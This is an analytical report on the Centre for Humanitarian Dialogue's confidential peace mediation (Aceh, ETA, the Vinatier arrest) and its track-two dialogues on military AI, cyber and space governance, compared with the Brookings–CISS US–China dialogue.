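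For *The HDC in Aceh* (2004), Konrad Huber interviewed participants to find out why the agreement had failed. He concluded that HD lacked the political authority to protect it. Indonesia didn't want an international organisation in a formal role after losing East Timor, and donor governments left the job to HD. Huber also questioned whether a ceasefire could last before a political settlement was reached. Barakat, Connolly and Large, in *Winning and losing in Aceh*, also stress the limits of using humanitarian access, as in the earlier pause, to reach a lasting solution. In 2005 the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari mediated an agreement that included the political settlement from the outset, and it ended the war.

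Huber's study appeared about a year after the Aceh agreement collapsed, while Whitfield's book on ETA came out seven years after the Geneva talks failed. Mediators can learn sooner from an open failure, but secrecy would not necessarily have saved the Aceh agreement, since the ETA talks were secret and also collapsed.

### What HD counts as a result

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) counts 55 "valuable results" in its report for 2025. The descriptions below come from its 2018 strategy, so HD may have revised them since.

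| Result | Number in 2025 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | 1 | HD reaches a conflict actor |
| Mandate or consent | 2 | One or more parties accept HD's help |
| New channel of communication | 4 | HD creates a reliable link with and between parties |
| Rapprochement or trust-building | 11 | The parties take steps to build confidence |
| Interim declaration or commitment | 17 | One or more parties make a promise short of a settlement |
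| Violence reduction or humanitarian access | 9 | The parties agree to limit violence or let aid through, perhaps informally |
| Peace agreement or conflict management settlement | 11 | The parties reach a formal settlement |

Of the 55 results, 35 are steps that come before any agreement to reduce violence. That is a fair picture of mediation, which is mostly preparation. But a first phone call counts as much as a treaty in the total, and one process could produce several results before reaching a settlement.

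The 11 agreements include one between states and one at national level. The other nine are local, and are probably the community agreements that HD reports from Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, many of them about natural resources. In 2018 HD reserved this category for formal settlements that international institutions and other stakeholders could verify and guarantee. HD does not explain how the community agreements meet that test, though they may well save lives. It counts another 537 "community results" separately. Most seem to be disputes that local mediators in the Sahel, whose networks HD set up, resolved on their own.

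In its 2018 strategy, HD promised "independent validation" of its results. The 2025 report names no outside body that checked its count of 55 results. It also does not list them, so readers cannot tell whether the total includes confidential ones.

Outsiders can confirm some of the events HD describes, such as the signing of the Lebanon-Cyprus border agreement, but HD's contribution is much harder to confirm. HD reports that it "helped to shape" a 30-day ceasefire covering infrastructure in Ukraine, and that its contacts in Libya helped avert the collapse of the 2020 ceasefire. Only the negotiators could say whether the first claim is right, and even they might not know whether the second is, because it concerns a collapse that didn't happen.

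### How secrecy skews the record

Suppose HD runs ten secret processes and three succeed. If the parties later let it discuss two of the successes and one of the failures, the public sees a success rate of two in three, when the true rate is three in ten.

Secrecy can also hide successes, because a government may never admit that it accepted an idea from a private foundation. *The HD Way* says that many of HD's greatest successes came from this kind of quiet work, so the published record could understate what HD has achieved. The record probably still leans towards success, though outsiders can't measure by how much, because HD and the negotiators have more reason to talk eventually about a success than about a failure.

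An HD annual report can leave out a whole project. *Annual report 2004* lists operational projects in Aceh, Darfur, Myanmar, the Middle East, the Philippines and Uganda, but not Spain, although HD now dates its ETA work to that year. The list may have been accurate, since the talks only began in 2005 and HD could have classed its earlier contacts as an assessment. Still, a reader in 2004 would not have learned of work that HD now counts among its achievements.

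HD could correct part of this bias by publishing how many confidential processes it closes each year without a result. If the total included enough processes, it would not identify any of them.

### Who holds a secret mediator to account?

HD answers that confidentiality does not remove internal control, because mediators and their supervisors must report to the board's Operations Committee. Slim goes further and writes that mediators must be ready to justify their decisions to the parties, other mediators and "society at large". He adds that they must say so when confidential information prevents a full account, and must never use confidentiality as an excuse for not being accountable.

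HD meets part of this standard. Its 2025 report acknowledges leaving out some progress because of confidentiality or because the situation was too volatile. However, neither the charter nor *The HD Way* sets a deadline for HD to give a public account of a finished process. Swiss law protects HD's archives, so an outsider in Switzerland cannot force HD to give one either.

Spain had a partial substitute, because parliament approved the policy and voters could remove the government that pursued it. They re-elected Zapatero in 2008. People living under an armed group or a military government have no such remedy if their rulers make a secret bargain.

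### The people outside the room

Secret talks also exclude most of the people they affect. This is hard to reconcile with HD's charter, which commits it to processes that can involve all parties who could help reduce violence, "including civil society and women". In *The HD Way*, HD answers that different people need to join at different stages. A few negotiators might test whether a deal is possible, and a wider group could then help decide its terms.

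In Aceh, local activists did have an early role, serving on the joint committees for aid and security during the humanitarian pause and on the monitoring teams, according to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation. But the wider dialogue on Aceh's future was due to come after the ceasefire. The agreement collapsed within months, which illustrates the risk that people whom mediators ask to wait will never be included.

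Whitfield argues that ETA's victims deserve full respect and rights but should not have a veto over policy. That is reasonable, because a veto for the people with most cause for anger could rule out talks altogether. But mediators can still ask victims what they need without telling them about a particular meeting, and once a settlement becomes public, victims will oppose it if it ignores them.

### Claiming credit

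HD wants to be known for both discretion and results, and these aims are in tension. In *The HD Way*, it describes itself as an organisation that "does not seek credit or visibility". Its 2018 strategy aimed to make HD the leading private diplomacy organisation, based largely on measurable results. Donors need some evidence of success, so HD can't stay entirely silent. Slim tells mediators not to exaggerate and to get the parties' consent before mentioning them in publicity.

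The end of ETA is a good test of HD's claims about its work because other people have written about it. HD's 2018 strategy presents ETA's disarmament and dissolution as the culmination of HD's own work. Vlad Corbu credits the disarmament to the Basque government, civil society groups in Spain and France, and unofficial international actors. He highlights one of those international actors, a verification commission set up by another mediation organisation, the Dialogue Advisory Group. Whitfield attributes the end of ETA's violence mainly to police pressure, public opposition and changes within ETA's political base, and describes the international help as "limited but essential".

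HD was more modest in its 2018 announcement, where it said it hoped it had "been able to contribute". But it also said that ETA had stopped its violence "unilaterally and unconditionally". Whitfield agrees that ETA acted unilaterally, in that it signed no peace agreement. "Unconditionally" is harder to defend, because ETA had insisted on assurances from the government and the secret road map set out steps for both sides. HD also qualifies its claims for 2025, writing that much of the progress "is not HD's alone", but readers still can't work out its share.

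### The arrest of Laurent Vinatier

Confidential work can also endanger the people who do it. Laurent Vinatier, a French political scientist, had advised HD on Russia and Eurasia since 2014, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia releases French political scientist in exchange for basketball player in custody* (2026). Russian authorities arrested him at a Moscow restaurant in June 2024 and accused him of collecting information about Russia's military activities without registering as a "foreign agent", a legal label Russia applies to people it considers to be under foreign influence.

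Vinatier pleaded guilty at once. Hoping for a lighter sentence, he went through a special procedure in which prosecutors did not have to present evidence in court. On 14 October 2024 the court sentenced him to three years in a penal colony. The Kyiv Post reports that an appeal court upheld the sentence in February 2025. In August 2025 news emerged of a further case against him, for espionage. The human rights organisation Memorial lists him among persecuted people.

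Russia released Laurent Vinatier on 8 January 2026 in exchange for Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player whom France had arrested on American hacking charges. *French Researcher Back in France After Prisoner Swap With Russia* (Touitou and Cornu, 2026) reports that Paris and Moscow had both signalled they were ready to resume dialogue. On the day of the exchange, the Russian security service FSB repeated its claim that Vinatier had collected military information as an HD employee (Caucasian Knot, 2026). HD's statement, *Release of our Colleague Laurent Vinatier*, described HD as an impartial organisation that talks to many officials and experts, and thanked "all parties involved", but did not discuss the charges against him.

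Outsiders can learn little about what Vinatier did from a guilty plea without evidence. Such an accusation is easy to bring against a mediator, because someone preparing a ceasefire may need to ask about front lines, weapons and what commanders would accept, and a security service can call those questions intelligence gathering. Records of the conversations might clear the mediator, but publishing them could expose the people who had agreed to talk. More openness might not have protected Vinatier anyway, since a government that wants a prisoner to exchange can find another pretext.

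The arrest also created a conflict of interest. Throughout 2025, while Russia held its colleague, HD shuttled between capitals to explore a settlement of the war in Ukraine. HD's rules already discourage it from criticising parties in public, and its colleague's detention gave it another reason not to anger Moscow. There is no sign that this changed its mediation, but Ukrainian officials could fairly have asked how HD was keeping its mediation separate from its concern for its colleague. HD's 2025 report mentions the imprisonment as an example of the security risks its staff face, but does not address that question.

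## What is publicly known about HD's dialogues on AI and other technology?

HD has convened at least four sets of talks on military AI, as well as others on cyber conflict and outer space. Most of them mainly address the risk of escalation. For example, a navy's software might mistake a fishing boat for a warship, or commanders might act on a machine's advice before they can check it, which could start a fight neither side wanted.

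Most of the known participants are academics, former officials or diplomats. A leak would rarely put them in the kind of danger a rebel delegate faces, so HD has less reason for secrecy here than in civil war talks. It still has some reason, because a serving officer won't speak frankly about flaws in his own army's weapons if he expects to read his words in a newspaper, and Chinese or American experts can come under suspicion at home for talking to the other side.

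### The draft Code of Conduct

HD's oldest AI project is probably a two-year consultation of Chinese, American and other experts, held partly online. It produced a draft code of conduct for weapons and related military systems in which AI plays a significant part. HD describes the participants as academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. A delegation from Europe and Latin America also took part.

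Some of these experts had already taken part in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. HD wanted to get them away from public positions and find out whether the countries with the most advanced technology could accept any common limits. It wanted to do this before AI-enabled systems became too common to restrict.

HD released the code. Its short announcement, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, does not list the individual restrictions, which are in the code itself. HD reports there that the experts agreed that "considering restrictions such as those outlined" could make these systems safer. This is weaker than agreeing to the restrictions, but the academics and retired officials involved had no authority to promise more.

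The consultation probably took place around 2020. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a series of unofficial US–China talks around then. He recalled in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that the participants were then working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The article does not mention HD, so these talks may be a different process with a similar aim.

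### Does HD still bring Chinese and American experts together on AI?

Shanahan's group may be the one that wrote HD's code. It later met in Thailand, in May 2024, to finish guidelines for testing military AI. A former senior US official described an exercise in which a weapon from one imaginary country kills a pilot from another because of a fault in the weapon's algorithm. The participants soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a lot of work on safety and transparency. The official said this helped persuade the Chinese side to go beyond general principles.

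Seven months later, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed a white paper on the same subject. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary published by the American think tank CNAS, lists 22 practices, including testing systems under conditions close to real use, planning for catastrophic errors, and agreeing standards for investigating serious incidents. The official in Thailand had proposed much the same kind of investigation, so the white paper very likely came out of those talks.

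The connection to HD is less certain. The CNAS summary describes the white paper's goal and participants in nearly the same words that HD uses for its code, and both mention "an international delegation" alongside the Americans and Chinese. Perhaps one organiser drafted both descriptions, or someone copied the earlier one. HD could have left the process after the code, stayed on quietly, or never belonged to the series that met in Thailand.

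The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's account of its work in 2025 lists Chinese–American discussions of maritime security, military rivalry, trade and rare earths, as well as "quiet shuttling of ideas" on nuclear risks. It lists no AI talks. There may have been none, or AI may have come up in the discussion of military rivalry or in confidential work, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

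The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) names the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as CISS's partner for talks with the United States on AI, and HD as its partner for talks with Europe. CISS seems to divide the work between them, but HD could still be working on AI with Americans and a different Chinese institution.

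### Four dialogues between China and Europe

HD and CISS held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The participants came from think tanks, universities, international organisations and technology companies. They began by sorting the risks into types and then worked through two scenarios.

In the first scenario, set at sea, a military decision-support system (software that analyses data and recommends what to do) misidentified a civilian vessel. The experts discussed how poor training data and automated decisions could cause such a mistake. They also noted that agencies and countries have no standard procedure for contacting each other after one, which could make a small incident worse. The second scenario concerned AI-enabled weapons in a land war. The experts discussed who is accountable for unintended harm, since the fault could lie with the system, its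 operator or the people overseeing the decision.

The experts' clearest recommendation was to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, so that people have time to judge and intervene. They also wanted governments to share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and to build confidence in steps, starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliability. They noted that private companies develop much of the technology, so states can't settle all of these issues among themselves.

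These ideas are sensible but general. The published outcomes contain no draft hotline agreement or notification procedure that a defence ministry could take up. The hosts also acknowledge that Chinese and European experts had different priorities on "certain issues", but they do not name those issues, which a negotiator would probably find the most useful thing to know.

The hosts recommend inviting officials from defence, foreign policy and governance institutions as observers in future, which suggests that few or none had attended. CISS has its own route to policymakers through its research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. The summary does not describe how the European experts passed on what they learned. CISS and HD recommend continuing the dialogue regularly, but the summary announces no fifth round.

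### Talks that involve governments

The Structured Dialogue on military AI and international security is closer to official diplomacy. Military and foreign ministry officials from 12 states attended its second meeting, which HD convened in Geneva in September 2025. They discussed how decision-support systems could escalate a conflict. HD says the group included states from the Gulf, Asia, Europe and Latin America, but does not name them.

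Outsiders therefore can't tell whether China, Russia or the United States took part. If they did, HD has a channel between the main military powers on one of the most sensitive questions in defence. Even without them, the meeting may have helped smaller states prepare for UN debates or decide what to ask of the companies that sell them these systems. HD says issues from the meeting fed into regional discussions, including those between China and Europe, but it reports no agreement.

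HD also held what it calls the first expert-level dialogue between South Korea and Japan on the governance of military AI. Defence, legal and technology specialists discussed escalation and confidence-building measures (steps such as announcing an exercise in advance so that the other side does not misread it). HD says the dialogue "broke down silos" but gives no outcome that an outsider could use to check this.

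Other organisations sometimes disclose HD's work. In 2024 South Korea and the Netherlands organised five regional consultations before an intergovernmental summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. According to *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, HD ran a one-day forecasting exercise before each of the four in-person consultations. HD thus had a small, supporting role in the preparations for the summit.

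### Cyber conflict and outer space

By HD's account, its cyber talks have come closer to changing policy than its AI talks. Senior cyber experts from China and India set up a study group on cybersecurity cooperation, and its recommendations are now under "higher level review". In a separate regional dialogue, states agreed on a framework for protecting critical infrastructure and on guidelines for national assessments of how to protect satellite navigation, which ships and aircraft depend on. HD does not name the region or the states.

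HD's work on outer space is newer. In 2025 it consulted what it calls key state actors and launched a programme on accidents, misunderstandings and miscalculations in orbit.

The table covers the main dialogues. "Not stated" means the organisers' announcements, summaries and reports omit the information, though a participant or funder may have disclosed it elsewhere.

| Dialogue | Dates | Place | Participants' names | Text | Funder | Effect on policy |
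|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct consultation | Two years, probably around 2020 | Not stated; partly online | Not stated | Draft code released | Not stated | Not stated |
| China–Europe on AI | Four dialogues, 2024–2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Summary released | Not stated | Not stated |
| Structured Dialogue, second meeting | September 2025 | Geneva | Not stated; states also unnamed | Not stated | Not stated | Issues fed into regional talks |
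| South Korea–Japan on AI | 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| China–India on cyber | 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Recommendations exist; release not stated | Not stated | Under higher-level review |
| Regional cyber dialogue | 2025 | Not stated | Not stated; states also unnamed | Framework and guidelines exist; release not stated | Not stated | Participating states agreed to both |

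Combining HD's statements does not reliably fill these gaps. For example, HD held meetings between Chinese and European experts in Beijing, The Hague and Berlin in 2025, but it describes them as being about nuclear risks and strategic stability. They could have been a separate series from the AI dialogues, so they do not establish where those dialogues took place.

### What does the AI work cost?

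HD does not publish a budget for AI. In 2025 it spent 8% of its operational spending, or at most CHF 3.6 million, on "digital conflict". That category also covers cyber conflict, outer space and a good deal of work on social media, such as a charter of digital ethics for journalists and influencers in Libya. If a third of the money went to social media and a third to cyber conflict, about CHF 1.2 million would be left for AI and outer space together.

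However, HD may pay for some AI talks from other budget lines. It reports the South Korea–Japan dialogue under its Asia work, and the Asia-Pacific and China programmes account for a separate 10% and 4% of spending. So CHF 3.6 million is the most HD could have spent on AI from its digital line, but its total spending on AI could be higher.

Counting meetings gives a similar figure. This estimate assumes that HD held four AI meetings in 2025: the one in Geneva, the South Korea–Japan dialogue and two of the four with China and Europe. It also assumes that each meeting cost CHF 100,000 to 150,000 for travel, rooms and interpreters, and that HD employed four people on AI at about the same cost each. The total would then be CHF 0.8 million to 1.2 million. The unit costs are guesses, and any confidential talks would add to the total. HD's AI work seems likely to have cost between CHF 0.5 million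 and 1.5 million, or roughly 1% to 3% of its spending.

A programme this small could depend on a single donor. A foundation or ministry that gave HD CHF 1 million might be one of its minor donors but pay for nearly all of its work on AI. The funder's identity therefore matters more here than one would expect from HD's overall budget.

### A more open dialogue on the same subject

Brookings and CISS have run their own dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, with American and Chinese experts. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Minderoo is the charity of Andrew Forrest, who was HD's "Global Patron" in 2022, but these links do not show that he funded HD's AI talks.

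The dates and places of many of the meetings are public. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*, the first was held in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and the second in Munich the following February, followed by two online rounds. By January 2025 there had been 11, according to Brookings (2025), and the next was due in Munich a month later.

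For the first 15 months, the two sides kept their discussions and findings confidential. Then Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who was president of Brookings, published a pair of signed essays. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) shows that the experts had discussed which targets and data should be off limits for AI-enabled weapons. Fu also disclosed a Chinese proposal to grade weapons by five levels of autonomy. Allen reported that both teams wanted such weapons to comply with international law and operate under human oversight, but made clear that the experts did not speak for their governments.

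Later publications show where the two sides differ. For Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the teams set out to write parallel American and Chinese definitions and did not force a compromise on each word. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes ways to decide which risks of an AI-related military crisis to tackle first, and three other participants reply under their own names:

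- Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, warns that an outsider can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI, so a country that wanted to check compliance might have to ask for dangerously intimate access.
- Sun Chenghao wants the major powers to agree on military uses of AI that are strictly off limits.
- Xiao Qian describes how China sees American export controls as an attempt to contain its AI development, and argues that the two countries have to rebuild basic trust first.

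The summary of the China–Europe dialogues contains nothing this specific, although CISS was the Chinese host of both series. Chinese sensitivities alone therefore can't explain why HD's series has no named participants or funder. European participants or a donor might have asked for anonymity, or HD might have followed its usual preference for a low profile without being asked.

### Did openness cost Brookings anything?

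The dialogue was still running after almost seven years, and in 2026 the American participant R. David Edelman discussed it on stage with Xiao at a UN conference in Geneva. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman attributes its difficulties mainly to the wider relationship between the two countries. He adds that governments keep "total deniability" because the experts do not represent them.

Publicity doesn't seem to have put officials off the subject either. The two teams had agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Brookings reported this before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar commitment in late 2024. This shows that publishing the experts' understanding left the governments free to adopt the same idea, though it doesn't prove that the experts influenced the presidents.

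The Thailand talks are a second example. Shanahan and his colleague asked DefenseScoop to publish nothing until the meeting was over, to "protect the process", but they were willing to discuss its agenda, its history and even its arguments. If the white paper did come from the same group, the article did not stop the group from finishing it.

Some drawbacks of publishing would be invisible, though. An official might have declined an invitation because Brookings publishes, and participants may soften their arguments when they know a signed paper will follow. Brookings keeps part of the process private for such reasons, and says that both sides "deliberately worked with discretion".

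HD also has more to lose than Brookings if an essay annoys a government. Brookings could lose a meeting on AI, while HD might lose a contact it needs for a ceasefire in an unrelated war. Officials at HD's Structured Dialogue could lose their jobs over a careless quotation, so naming them would be much riskier than naming retired generals. These are good reasons to keep serving officials anonymous, but weaker reasons to withhold the dates of a finished series of expert talks or the name of the foundation or ministry that paid for it.
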